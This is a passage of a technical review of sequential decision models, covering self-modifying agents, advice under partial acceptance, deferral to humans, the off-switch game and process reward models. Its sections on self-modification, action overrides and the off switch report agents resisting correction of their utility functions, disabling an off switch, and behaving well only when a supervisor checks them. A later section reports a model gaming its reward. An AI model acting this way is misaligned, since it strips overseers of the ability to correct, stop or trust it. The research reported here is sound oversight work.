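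Giving something up to remove a later option is called *precommitment*. Odysseus did this when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives a more ordinary example, a retirement plan that takes money from each paycheck, requires a month's notice to stop and charges a penalty for withdrawals. These methods improve the result by limiting what the finisher can do.

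Resolute choice would have the advantage of requiring no ropes or penalties. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier argue that a rational person follows whatever way of deliberating serves their concerns best overall, even when it calls for an act that doesn't serve them best. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests this idea. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that would make you painfully ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to keep the money, but you can hardly intend to drink it if you know that tomorrow you'll have no reason to. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that a person who did well to adopt the plan should go through with it. Many philosophers find that absurd. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resisting temptation usually requires such resolve. Someone surfing the web instead of writing a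 memo only has to stop in time to finish it, whether or not they planned exactly when to stop.

A starter who expects to be resolute also has to be right about it. If the professor accepts because he trusts his resolve, and then puts off the review, he gets −1, just as the naive chooser does. Hey and Lotito ran an experiment that recorded both people's decisions and how they valued the choices ahead. They found that most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and very few were sophisticated. At least in that setting, few people planned around their own later choices the way actualism recommends.

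### Agents that can rewrite themselves

The professor's preferences change whether or not he wants them to, but a program that can edit its own code could choose how its preferences change. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study an agent whose every action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the policy it will use at the next step. In a second version of their model, the agent selects its next *utility function*, which scores how good each history of events is. They assume that the agent can make any change at any time and knows what the change will do.

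What the agent chooses depends on how its designers define the value of the future:

| Value function | Scores the future by | Expects later choices to come from | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present policy | seeks it |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it has just selected | avoids harmful changes |

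Let G be the agent's present policy, F the policy it selects for the next step, and u the score from its present utility function. The ignorant and realistic values of an action then differ in one letter:

ignorant: E[ u + γV^G ]

realistic: E[ u + γV^F ]

Suppose an expert at s₀ in the two-step example can take the risky step in two ways. One leaves the expert unchanged, and the other damages its judgment so that it will have to guess at s₂. The ignorant value is 1 for both, so the expert might pick the damaging one by accident. The realistic value is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

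Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each definition. A hedonistic agent acts optimally by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome the highest score. For an ignorant agent, changing the next policy does not affect the value, so an optimal agent may change it or not. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will perform just as well by the original utility function in the situations the agent actually reaches. The proofs assume that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utility functions depend on which modifications it has made.

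Their example is a chess program with a bug in its text interface that would let it permanently set its own utility to 1. A hedonistic agent would do this, but a realistic agent would not, because its later self would no longer care about winning and would play worse chess. The result doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the board program that reports its wins, since that changes the agent's input but not its utility function.

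Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already shown that an agent will not modify its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition. This matters because, under the condition, even an ignorant agent would leave its utility function unchanged, since it sees neither gain nor loss in modifying itself.

A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its original utility function, because a corrected successor would score lower on that function. It may also modify itself to stop exploring or learning new values if exploring and learning lower its expected score.

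### When someone else can override the action

When a supervisor stops a robot or a fault makes its arm slip, the action carried out is not the one the robot's policy chose. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, represent this with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. It adds one rule to the usual model of reinforcement learning, which gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the state and the agent's policy. The rule can depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other states before letting it proceed.

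In the ordinary model, maximizing total reward and solving the standard equations for optimal values produce the same policy, but with overrides they can produce different ones. Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody interfered. What SARSA learns depends on which next action it uses. "Virtual" SARSA draws that action from the agent's own policy and, like Q-learning, ignores overrides. "Empirical" SARSA uses the action that was actually carried out, so it accounts for later overrides but not for an override of the current action. Methods that search for whole policies with high total reward, such as evolution strategies, account for both kinds of override.

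Suppose a supervisor will replace an expert's choice at s₂ with a coin flip. At s₀, Q-learning still values the risky step at 1 and takes it, while empirical SARSA values it at 0 and chooses the safe option.

Langlois and Everitt prove convergence for agents that store a separate value for each state and action and try every action in every state infinitely often, with suitable learning rates. Empirical SARSA converges only if a solution also exists, and they give an example where none does. They also test the methods in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent can disable an off switch that a supervisor might use to stop it. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random.

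| Learning method | Overrides it takes into account | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | none | no | yes |
| Virtual SARSA | none | no | yes |
| Empirical SARSA | later ones | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | all | yes | no |

No method did what a designer would want in both worlds. An agent that ignores interference has no reason to resist its supervisor, but it also has no reason to protect itself from damage. Virtual SARSA learns about the policy it is following and still behaves like Q-learning, which rules out earlier researchers' suggestion that this kind of learning is what separates the methods.

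In a third experiment, the agent chose between a simulated task and a real one that paid more. Both had a flaw that the agent could exploit for extra reward. Whenever the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation, and aborted the real task with a heavy penalty if the policy exploited the flaw there. Q-learning and virtual SARSA chose the real task, tried to exploit it and kept getting caught. Empirical SARSA chose the simulated task, where the supervisor didn't check its policy. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Each method produced the same behavior in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that kept getting caught arguably preferable, despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

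A designer can sometimes get the right behavior in both grid worlds by choosing what the learner treats as interference. If Q-learning records the move the agent intended, instead of the random one the whisky caused, then drunkenness becomes part of how the world responds to the agent's actions, and the agent learns to avoid the bottle. The off switch can remain an override that the agent ignores. This works only when the override depends only on the state and what the policy would do there, which rules out a supervisor who examines the agent's behavior in other situations.

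## Models of advice and deferral

When an assistant only gives advice, the person can override it at any step. The *acceptance rate* is the probability that the person follows a given piece of advice. If it is below 1, the person's own habits determine some of the actions. An assistant that always recommends the best action can then leave the person worse off than having no assistant.

### When the best action is bad advice

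Dieckow and Murena built the two-step example to show this. Without advice, their inexperienced user takes the safe step at s₀, for a return of 0.5, and would guess if they reached s₂. An assistant then recommends the optimal route, which is the risky step followed by the winning action. The user accepts each recommendation with probability a and otherwise acts as they would have alone.

At s₂, the user either accepts and gets +1 or guesses and gets 0 on average, so reaching s₂ is worth a. At s₀, the user either accepts and reaches s₂ or takes the safe 0.5. The expected return is therefore

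(1 − a) × 0.5 + a × a = (1 − a)/2 + a²

| Acceptance rate a | Return with optimal-route advice | Return without advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The advice does harm when the user follows recommendations at a rate a between 0 and 0.5, and the harm is greatest at 0.25. The user needs help at both s₀ and s₂, and following the first recommendation helps only if they are likely to follow the second. With advice, the user chooses correctly at s₂ with probability a + (1 − a)/2, which exceeds the earlier threshold of 0.75 exactly when a exceeds 0.5. When a is below 0.5, the assistant should recommend the safe step at s₀, but it should still name the winning action to anyone who reaches s₂.

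The formula assumes that the user decides anew at each step whether to follow the advice. Someone who decides once whether to trust the assistant gets 1 with probability a and 0.5 otherwise, which is never worse than having no advice. At a = 0.25, that person averages 0.625. The advice hurts only people who follow it into s₂ and then stop following it.

Dieckow and Murena also tested their approach on simulated users in a grid world. The users walk toward a target worth +1 and lose 0.01 per move, while landmarks along the way attract or repel them. Across 20 random sets of these preferences, advice that accounted for the user's habits and acceptance rate gave higher and steadier returns than optimal-route advice, especially when acceptance was low. Among the errors tested in the assistant's assumed acceptance rate, large overestimates hurt performance most.

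An assistant meeting a new user has to estimate these things as it goes. Dieckow and Murena's version updates its estimates after every move, and allows for the chance that a user who made the recommended move would have made it anyway. In a map with strongly repellent areas and acceptance rates up to 0.3, it did as well as an assistant that knew the true values. With a user who moved at random, it did about as well as optimal-route advice, so a poor model of the user's habits did little harm to its performance there. They have not yet tried the method with people or outside this toy environment.

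### Planning for partial acceptance

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, developed the general theory. They treat the policy that actually runs as a mixture: the advice with probability a, and the person's usual policy otherwise. The value of a state under the best advice is then

V(s) = max over x of [ a × Q(s, x) + (1 − a) × Q(s, the person's usual choice) ]

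where x is the recommended action and Q is the continuation value with the same mixture making every later choice. Since the second term doesn't depend on x, the best recommendation is the action with the highest Q. The finisher, in other words, is neither the assistant nor the unaided person, but the two combined. Standard methods for computing optimal policies can solve this problem after a small change to its rewards and transition probabilities.

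Advice that ignores the mixture can be much worse than no advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any acceptance rate strictly between 0 and 1, and any size of loss, there is a task in which advising the optimal route leaves the person that much worse off than their usual policy. In the task they use for the proof, the optimal route collects an extra reward of 0.1 but passes through a state the person doesn't normally visit, where their habit leads to a permanent loss. They give the example of a doctor and a newly introduced treatment. With a discount factor of 0.99, their formula gives the person a return of about 98 without advice. Always accepting the advice would raise that by 0.1, but accepting it nine times in ten would lower it by 17.6. The advice helps only if the person accepts it more than 99.9% of the time.

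Their tests on more ordinary problems gave smaller losses. In one, an operator decides each period whether to repair a gradually failing machine or wait. If the operator always waits after refusing advice, the usual optimal policy remains the best advice at acceptance rates of 0.88 and above, but at lower rates it loses up to 13.34% of the achievable return. If the operator would at least repair a broken machine, the loss is about 0.5% at acceptance rates down to 0.35 and reaches 4.01% at lower rates. The assistant therefore needs to know what the person does after refusing, as well as how often they refuse.

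When each case is separate, as with patients who arrive independently, a choice in one case doesn't change the next, so the best action is also the best advice at any acceptance rate. The same is true in any state where the person's usual policy already achieves the optimal value.

Another of their results helps explain why overestimating acceptance is the more dangerous mistake. Advice planned for an acceptance rate a is also the best choice against an opponent who can set the rate anywhere from a to 1 at every step, because the opponent does the most harm by holding it at a. So an assistant that underestimates acceptance, but knows the user's habits, never leaves the user worse off than without advice. It may still miss a better option. In the two-step example, an assistant that assumes 0.4 when the true rate is 0.8 recommends the safe step, and the user gets 0.5 instead of 0.74. An overestimate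 reduces the user's result by at most 0.0625 in that example, but in longer tasks the loss has no limit.

Treating people as either accepting or refusing advice is also a simplification. A driver may partly follow a driving assistant's recommendation by accelerating somewhat harder than it recommends. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) instead assigns a probability to each action the person might take after each recommendation. The assistant can then choose the recommendation whose likely response is best. For this driver, that may mean recommending a gentler acceleration than the target.

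### Staying silent

An assistant can also leave a step to the person. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) add this option and subtract a fixed penalty for every recommendation. They prove that the resulting policy makes a recommendation only where the best advice from then on would gain at least as much as the penalty, compared with giving no further advice. They also let the acceptance rate vary with the situation and the recommendation, because people may refuse a drastic move more often than a mild one.

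The method was tested on simulated players of a game in which a bird flies across a grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. One type of player chased stars and the other avoided walls. With a penalty of 0.3, the assistant was mostly silent for the star-chaser in the stretch with many stars and few walls, and for the wall-avoider in the stretch that was nearly all walls.

"Acceptance" has a slightly different meaning in this model, and the difference can determine whether a recommendation helps or hurts. For Dieckow and Murena, a user who refuses goes back to their own policy and may still make the recommended choice. For Chen and colleagues, refusing means doing something else. If a guesser at s₂ has an acceptance rate of 0.25, a recommendation raises their chance of choosing correctly from 0.5 to 0.625 under the first definition. Under the second, it lowers the chance to 0.25, so it is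 better not to recommend anything. An acceptance rate estimated under one definition therefore can't be used unchanged in the other model.

One of Chen and colleagues' learning algorithms starts by assuming that the person will accept all advice, and lowers its estimate when the person refuses. They prove a limit on how many attempts at the task will go poorly before the advice is nearly optimal. But the algorithm overestimates acceptance in the early attempts, which is the kind of error that did the most harm in Dieckow and Murena's test, so the person gets worse results while it learns.

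Giving advice too often can lower the rate at which people accept it. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) gives the example of a car that warns its driver about collisions every time they park in their own garage. In the paper's model, advice is always right, and the chance that a person heeds it depends on how engaged they are. Each piece of advice they didn't need cuts their engagement by 30%, while advice that prevents a mistake restores some of it. After five unnecessary pieces of advice, a person who started out fully engaged would heed the next one 17% of the time. If they get 30% of unfamiliar decisions right on their own, their chance of getting the next one right with advice is 42%, compared with 100% if they were still fully engaged.

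In a simulated run of 100 decisions, the person got 91% right when the assistant planned around engagement, 85% with constant advice and 77% with no advice. When familiar and unfamiliar decisions alternated at random, planned advice beat constant advice by only three points, 86.6% to 83.6%. The gap disappeared when the person got 80% or fewer of the familiar decisions right, because advice could then help them on every decision. Steyvers and Mayer assume that the person can tell what would have happened without the advice, which real people often can't, and they have not checked the model against human behavior.

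*Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) makes a similar assumption about patients who receive daily treatment recommendations. The recommendations can become a burden, and following them can tire patients or make them more confident. The program has to learn each patient's reactions during treatment. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) considers someone who may also consult their own AI assistant before acting, so an adviser has to predict how that person will combine the two recommendations.

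### Proposals that are hard to check

People may also reject good advice because checking it takes too much work. A programmer who would accept a small patch might turn down a better but sweeping rewrite. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the chance of acceptance as

P(accept) = σ( κ × [ gain − ρ × d² ] )

The gain is how much the person would value the change, and d is the distance between the changed version and the current one. ρ measures how burdensome the person finds checking, and κ measures how sharply they respond to the difference. The function σ converts the result to a probability, mapping 0 to one half. The table uses the paper's illustrative values of κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, and sets the gain equal to d.

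| Distance | Chance of acceptance | Expected gain | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 4.5 |

The last column is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one response reveals about an unknown quantity. It is highest near a distance of 3, where the person rejects more than four in five proposals. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative proposal is one the person will probably reject. An assistant that always seeks acceptance will therefore be slow to learn how much this person can check.

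They tested a planner that looks two proposals ahead and accounts for the information each answer would provide. In simulations where checking was burdensome, it guided users to their preferred outcome 51.5% of the time, against 21.5% for the best planner that looked only one proposal ahead. With perfect information about the user, the rate was 99%. When checking was less burdensome, the planner had no advantage. In a second task, it used its first proposal to find out which of two goals the user preferred, and reached the right one 81.5% of the time. A planner that looked equally far ahead but didn't account for this information did so 55.5% of the time. The average value to the user rose much less, from 4.54 to 4.73, because even the wrong goal was worth 4 out of 5.

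The simulated users followed the same formula that the planner assumed, which makes the planner's task easier than with real people. Distance may also be a poor measure of checking effort. Zhu and colleagues point out that for code, the effort may depend on how the parts rely on one another.

### Deferring to someone who also makes mistakes

With *deferral*, a machine passes a case, or the rest of a task, to a person or another model. The oldest approach is to have a classifier reject cases it is unsure about, at a fixed cost γ per rejection. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed cost with the person's own expected loss and called the result *learning to defer*. For each case, with s = 1 if the machine passes it on and s = 0 if not, the two objectives are:

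rejecting: (1 − s) × machine's loss + s × γ

deferring: (1 − s) × machine's loss + s × person's loss

Rejection and deferral are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case. Otherwise they can disagree about which cases the machine should hand to the person. Suppose the loss is the chance of an error and γ, the fixed penalty for rejecting, is 0.2. If the machine errs on 30% of one kind of case and the person errs on 40%, a rejecting machine hands these cases to the person and makes the result worse. If the machine errs on 10% of another kind and the person errs on 2%, it keeps cases it should have handed over.

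Madras and colleagues give the example of a system for detecting melanoma that is unreliable on tumors without pigment. If the doctor is even less reliable on these tumors, the system should decide despite its uncertainty. If the doctor is biased against a group of patients and the system is less biased, the system should also defer less often on that group. In tests with simulated decision-makers, some biased or inconsistent, learning to defer improved the accuracy or fairness of the combined decisions.

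This method requires data on which cases the person gets wrong, not just how many. Madras and colleagues suggest training on decisions from many people, since people tend to share weaknesses. Such data is easier to find, but it fits the system to a typical person. A specialist in tumors without pigment would then receive too few of the cases they handle best.

### Deferring before things go wrong

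Learning to defer treats each case separately. In a longer task, the machine's next step changes the work the person will take over, so the machine has to decide both whether and when to hand over.

Suppose a handoff carries a penalty of 0.05 and can happen now or after one more machine step. That step is equally likely to lead to a good state or a bad one. An expert who takes over now succeeds with probability 0.8. From the good state, the machine succeeds with probability 0.9 and the expert with probability 0.95. From the bad state, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. A novice would succeed with probability 0.5 now, at most 0.9 from the good state and 0.1 from the bad one.

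| Available finisher | Hand over now | Wait, good state | Wait, bad state | Average from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 | 0.90 (a tie between machine and expert) | 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 (expert takes over) | 0.625 |
| Novice | 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 | 0.90 (machine continues) | 0.20 (machine continues) | 0.55 |

If an expert is available, the machine should hand over immediately, before anything has gone wrong. If it waits for the bad state, even the expert will usually fail. If only a novice is available, the machine should finish the task itself, and this would be true even if handing over carried no penalty. If the machine doesn't know who will take over, it should hand over now whenever the chance of getting an expert is above one in three.

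*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) turned this comparison into a general method. At each step, the method compares having the expert act now, with a penalty c, to having the machine act now. The expert takes over for only one step at a time, so both options allow for later deferrals. The method repeats the comparison under many plausible models of how the patient's condition might change, and defers if the expert option is better in enough of them.

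They compared it with methods that judge each step separately, including learning to defer, by Madras and colleagues, and a 2020 method by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag. Madras and colleagues train separate functions for predicting and deferring, while Mozannar and Sontag train a single predictor that treats deferral as one more possible answer. The table gives total reward, excluding deferral costs.

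| Test | Machine alone | Expert alone | Madras and colleagues' method | Mozannar and Sontag's method | Pre-emptive deferral | Share of steps it deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed example | −1.8 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Simulated diabetes | 13.2 | 34.2 | 35.4 | −15.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV records, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV records, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 8.8 | 46% |

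Pre-emptive deferral had the highest reward in every test, though its lead over the expert in the first HIV case is within the margin of error. Looking ahead made little difference in the diabetes test, because the effects of treatment there show up quickly. A version that used only immediate rewards scored 36.8, almost the same as pre-emptive deferral. The "experts" were treatment policies rather than clinicians, and the one in the diabetes test was produced by reinforcement learning.

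The method learns how the expert acts from past records and assumes that whoever takes over will act the same way. If the records come from specialists and a trainee is on duty, it will hand over too early, which in the example above means getting 0.45 when 0.55 was available. It also depends on a good model of the patient. In the constructed example, where the best treatment changed partway through, a version that assumed fixed conditions deferred at every step and did no better than the expert alone.

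### Passing control back and forth

Joshi and colleagues keep the machine's policy fixed and choose only when to defer. Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, train the machine's policy along with the rule for deferring. In *triage*, this rule determines whether the person or the machine acts in each state, and control can return to the machine after the person acts. Neither the person nor the machine is therefore the finisher in the ordinary sense. The value of giving the person control now depends on the person's next action and on everything the person and the machine do afterward.

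A machine that acts only in some states doesn't need to perform well in the others. The machine's best policy and the best division of the states depend on each other, so Straitouri and colleagues improve both together.

Straitouri and colleagues also account for how switching control affects the person, which the other models mostly leave out. Taking control at unpredictable moments requires attention, and people may perform worse than they do alone. Records of people working alone would then overstate how well they finish after a handoff. The system is therefore trained in two stages. The first uses records of the person working alone, which is safe because nobody has to share control with an untrained machine. The second uses data from the person and machine working together, so the system can adjust to any change in the person's behavior. The method outperformed several alternatives in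 a simulated driving task, but it assumes that the person's choices depend only on the current state. This would not hold for someone who needs a few moments to readjust after each switch.

### The off switch

Sometimes the person decides only whether the machine may go ahead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose objective is to do what is best for a person, but which is uncertain how much the person would value its plan. The robot can carry out the plan at once without asking the person, for an unknown value U; switch itself off, for a value of 0; or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

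If the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The person allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, which is what the robot would have done with the same knowledge. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. If the robot gives the plan a 70% chance of being worth +1 and a 30% chance of being worth −1, acting immediately is worth 0.4 on average, while waiting is worth 0.7 because the person stops the plan when it is bad.

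A person who makes mistakes can reverse this. If the person decides correctly with probability p whatever the plan, waiting is worth 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3, which exceeds 0.4 only if p is above 0.7. When the stakes are equal, the person has to be right more often than the robot's best guess. A robot that is certain has a reason to wait only if the person never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

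They go on to consider a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (how steeply the person's chance of allowing the plan rises with its value) − |μ| × (the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the person can tell good plans from bad ones. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the bell curve and this kind of error are usually unrealistic. It proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

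Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot more uncertain so that it always waits reduces its usefulness, especially when it has many actions to choose from. A robot that knows less than it could about what the person wants will often propose the wrong plan.

The robot also needs an accurate estimate of how good the person's judgment is. If the estimate is too high, the robot will let a confused person stop a good plan or approve a bad one. A robot that underestimates the person will bypass someone who could have corrected it, and the person then has no chance to show that they were right. Even with a rational person, the result assumes that their decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot that could learn about U in another way might have a reason to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

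## Training experiments: scoring a step by sampling its completions

An assistant or robot that plans around a person has to estimate how well that person will do, but a language model's performance is easier to measure. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can have a model finish the same partial solution several times and count how often it gets the answer right. Developers use these counts to train process reward models, which score individual steps. An *outcome reward model* is simpler and gives the whole solution a single score. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes two main uses for step scores: ranking or steering a model's attempts while it works on a problem, and rewarding individual steps during training.

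### From human judgments to completions

Early process reward models learned from human judgments of individual steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2024) had people judge whether each step of a solution was correct, and released 800,000 of these judgments. Training on them worked significantly better than training on final answers alone, and the resulting system solved 78% of a representative sample from MATH, a set of competition math problems. But these labels are expensive, especially for problems that few people can check.

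*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human judges with a second model, the completer. It defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and had the completer finish the solution eight times from each step. A step's *soft* label is the share of those completions that reach the correct answer. Its *hard* label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

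A soft label estimates the continuation value for a completer that gets one try, while a hard label describes a completer that gets eight tries and needs only one success. If a single try succeeds 10% of the time, the hard label has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of being 1. Soft labels are noisy. With eight completions per step, the estimated difference between a step worth 0.1 and a step worth 0.3 has a standard error of 0.19, almost as large as the true difference of 0.2.

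The completer had 7 billion parameters, but some of the solutions in the tests came from models almost ten times that size. For those solutions, a high score meant that a much smaller model could probably finish from that step. Even so, when DeepSeek-67B produced 256 solutions to each MATH problem, picking one by its step scores gave 47.0% accuracy, against 45.4% for a majority vote and 45.3% for an outcome reward model. Using the scores as rewards in training raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Mistral-7B, from 28.6% to 33.0%, while outcome rewards raised it to 31.3%.

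Completion labels are now a standard baseline. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the same two formulas as *Math-Shepherd*, and *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* compares its method with soft labels. Researchers still disagree about what a step's score should mean. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines it as the probability of a correct final answer given the solution so far, whereas *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines correctness by the position of the first wrong step. Some newer scoring models, including one in *ScalePRM* (2025), write out their reasoning before judging each step.

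Process reward models have also spread beyond mathematics. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) applies them to data analysis and describes earlier versions for web navigation and software engineering. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that in such tasks it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so its quality has to be estimated from the eventual outcome. The choice of finisher then matters even more, because there may be no independent standard to check the scores against.

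### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, built their method around that choice. They call the model they want to improve the "base policy" (written π here) and the finisher that scores its steps the "prover policy" (μ). They argue that a step's score should be its advantage under the prover, meaning how much the step changes the prover's chance of success.

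One reason for using advantage instead of Q comes from *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, samples several next steps for each, and keeps only the highest-scoring extended solutions. In the paper's example, one step from a promising position lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and another from a less promising position raises it by 0.20. Ranking by Q keeps the first and drops the second, because Q mixes the quality of the step with the quality of the position before it.

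Q also rewards steps that make no progress. If a strong prover can solve a problem from the start, it can still solve it after the question has been restated, so the restatement gets a high Q and an advantage of about zero. When Setlur and colleagues added the prover's Q to the training reward, their model learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". In one case it then miscalculated the number of ways to choose a committee of 4 from 25 people, giving 104,005 instead of 12,650.

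Within a single state, Q and advantage differ only by a constant, so they rank the available steps in the same order. The choice between them matters when search compares steps from different states, or when training uses only a few sampled steps at a time.

The score they actually use combines the two policies:

Q^π(s, a) + α × A^μ(s, a)

The first term is the base policy's chance of success after the step, and α sets the weight on the prover's advantage. The prover has to be a different policy from the base policy. Otherwise the second term would add nothing in reinforcement learning, because standard methods already adjust each step's probability according to its advantage under the current policy. A *process advantage verifier* is a model trained to predict the prover's advantages, which avoids running new completions for every step.

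### Provers that are too weak or too strong

A prover that almost always fails gives nearly every step an advantage of zero, and so does a prover that almost always succeeds. One way to vary a prover's strength is to let the base policy try K times and keep a correct answer if it finds one. If a single try succeeds with probability Q, this *best-of-K* prover succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − Q)^K

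Take a step that raises Q from 0.1 to 0.3:

| Tries K | Success before the step | Success after the step | Advantage of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

With four tries, the step's advantage is twice what it is with one. With 32, the prover would probably have succeeded without the step, so the step hardly matters. The best K depends on how hard the problem is. It is 5 for this step, about 54 for a step that raises Q from 0.01 to 0.03, and 1 for a step that raises Q from 0.6 to 0.8. A prover that works well on hard problems may therefore be useless on easy ones.

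Setlur and colleagues saw the same result in a small constructed task, where a model had to produce a sequence containing a hidden pattern. They controlled the prover's strength with a single number. The model started at a strength of about 5, and only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped. With a prover of strength 10, the model reached 100% accuracy in 350 training rounds, while training on outcomes alone was ineffective.

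They then proposed a general result with two conditions. The prover has to distinguish between the steps that the base policy takes, and it must not disagree too much with the base policy about which steps are better. For a small training update of size η, and with α set to 1, their appendix derives this lower bound on the improvement, up to a constant:

η × the average over states of [ Var(A^μ) + mean(A^μ × A^π) ]

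Here the variance and mean are over the steps the base policy might take. The variance is large when the prover's chance of success depends heavily on which step was taken, and the second term is negative when steps that help one policy tend to hurt the other.

The proof contains a reversed sign, however, and the bound does not hold as stated. The performance difference lemma gives the improvement from a small update directly:

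η × the average over states of [ Var(A^π) + mean(A^μ × A^π) ]

The prover now appears only in the second term, which depends on how widely each policy's advantages vary and how well they correlate. Both conditions still apply, but they are multiplied instead of added. A prover whose advantages differ widely between steps gives no immediate benefit if those differences don't correspond to differences in the base policy's advantages.

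The two-step example shows why. Suppose the base policy chooses correctly at s₂ with probability 0.75, so the risky and safe steps are both worth 0.5 under it. Under an expert prover, the risky step is worth much more than the safe one. But taking the risky step more often at s₀ gains nothing until the base policy also improves at s₂. If the base policy chooses correctly at s₂ with probability only 0.6, taking the risky step more often makes its results worse at first.

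A best-of-K prover always ranks two steps in the same order as the base policy's own Q. Other provers can disagree with the base policy, so the choice of α matters too. If the base policy can only guess at s₂ and the prover is an expert, the combined score is 0 for the risky step and 0.5 − 0.5α for the safe one, so the risky step, which the expert prefers, scores higher once α is above 1. AggreVaTe has the same weakness on the narrow road. In mathematics, the closest equivalent would be a clever method that the prover can carry through but the base policy can't. Setlur and colleagues used an α of 0.2 to 0.5 for search, but 3 and 5 for reinforcement learning, where the base policy can improve at the later steps during training.

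### What worked for the Gemma models

The main experiments used Google's open Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers first trained each one on MATH solutions. To train the verifiers, they collected more than 300,000 partial solutions per base policy and estimated the value of each from 20 completions. Covering more partial solutions worked better when the budget for completions was small, but with a larger budget it was better to complete each one more often.

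Beam search with the combined score was more than 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and picking one with an outcome reward model, for the same amount of computing. When the 2B model was the base policy, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. The researchers also tried the three models as provers for one another:

| Model to improve | Use of the scores | Provers compared | Best prover |
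|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | search | 2B, 9B, 27B | 9B |
| 9B | search | 2B, 9B, 27B | 27B |
| 27B | search | 2B, 9B, 27B | 9B |
| 2B | reinforcement learning | 2B, 9B | 2B |
| 9B | reinforcement learning | 2B, 9B | 2B |

The 27B model did better with the 9B model as its prover than with itself. This is good evidence that the most capable finisher isn't always the most informative, but weaker evidence that a prover should be less capable than the model it scores. The 9B prover was both weaker than the 27B model and different from it, and the comparison included no larger model, so a stronger and different prover might have done better still.

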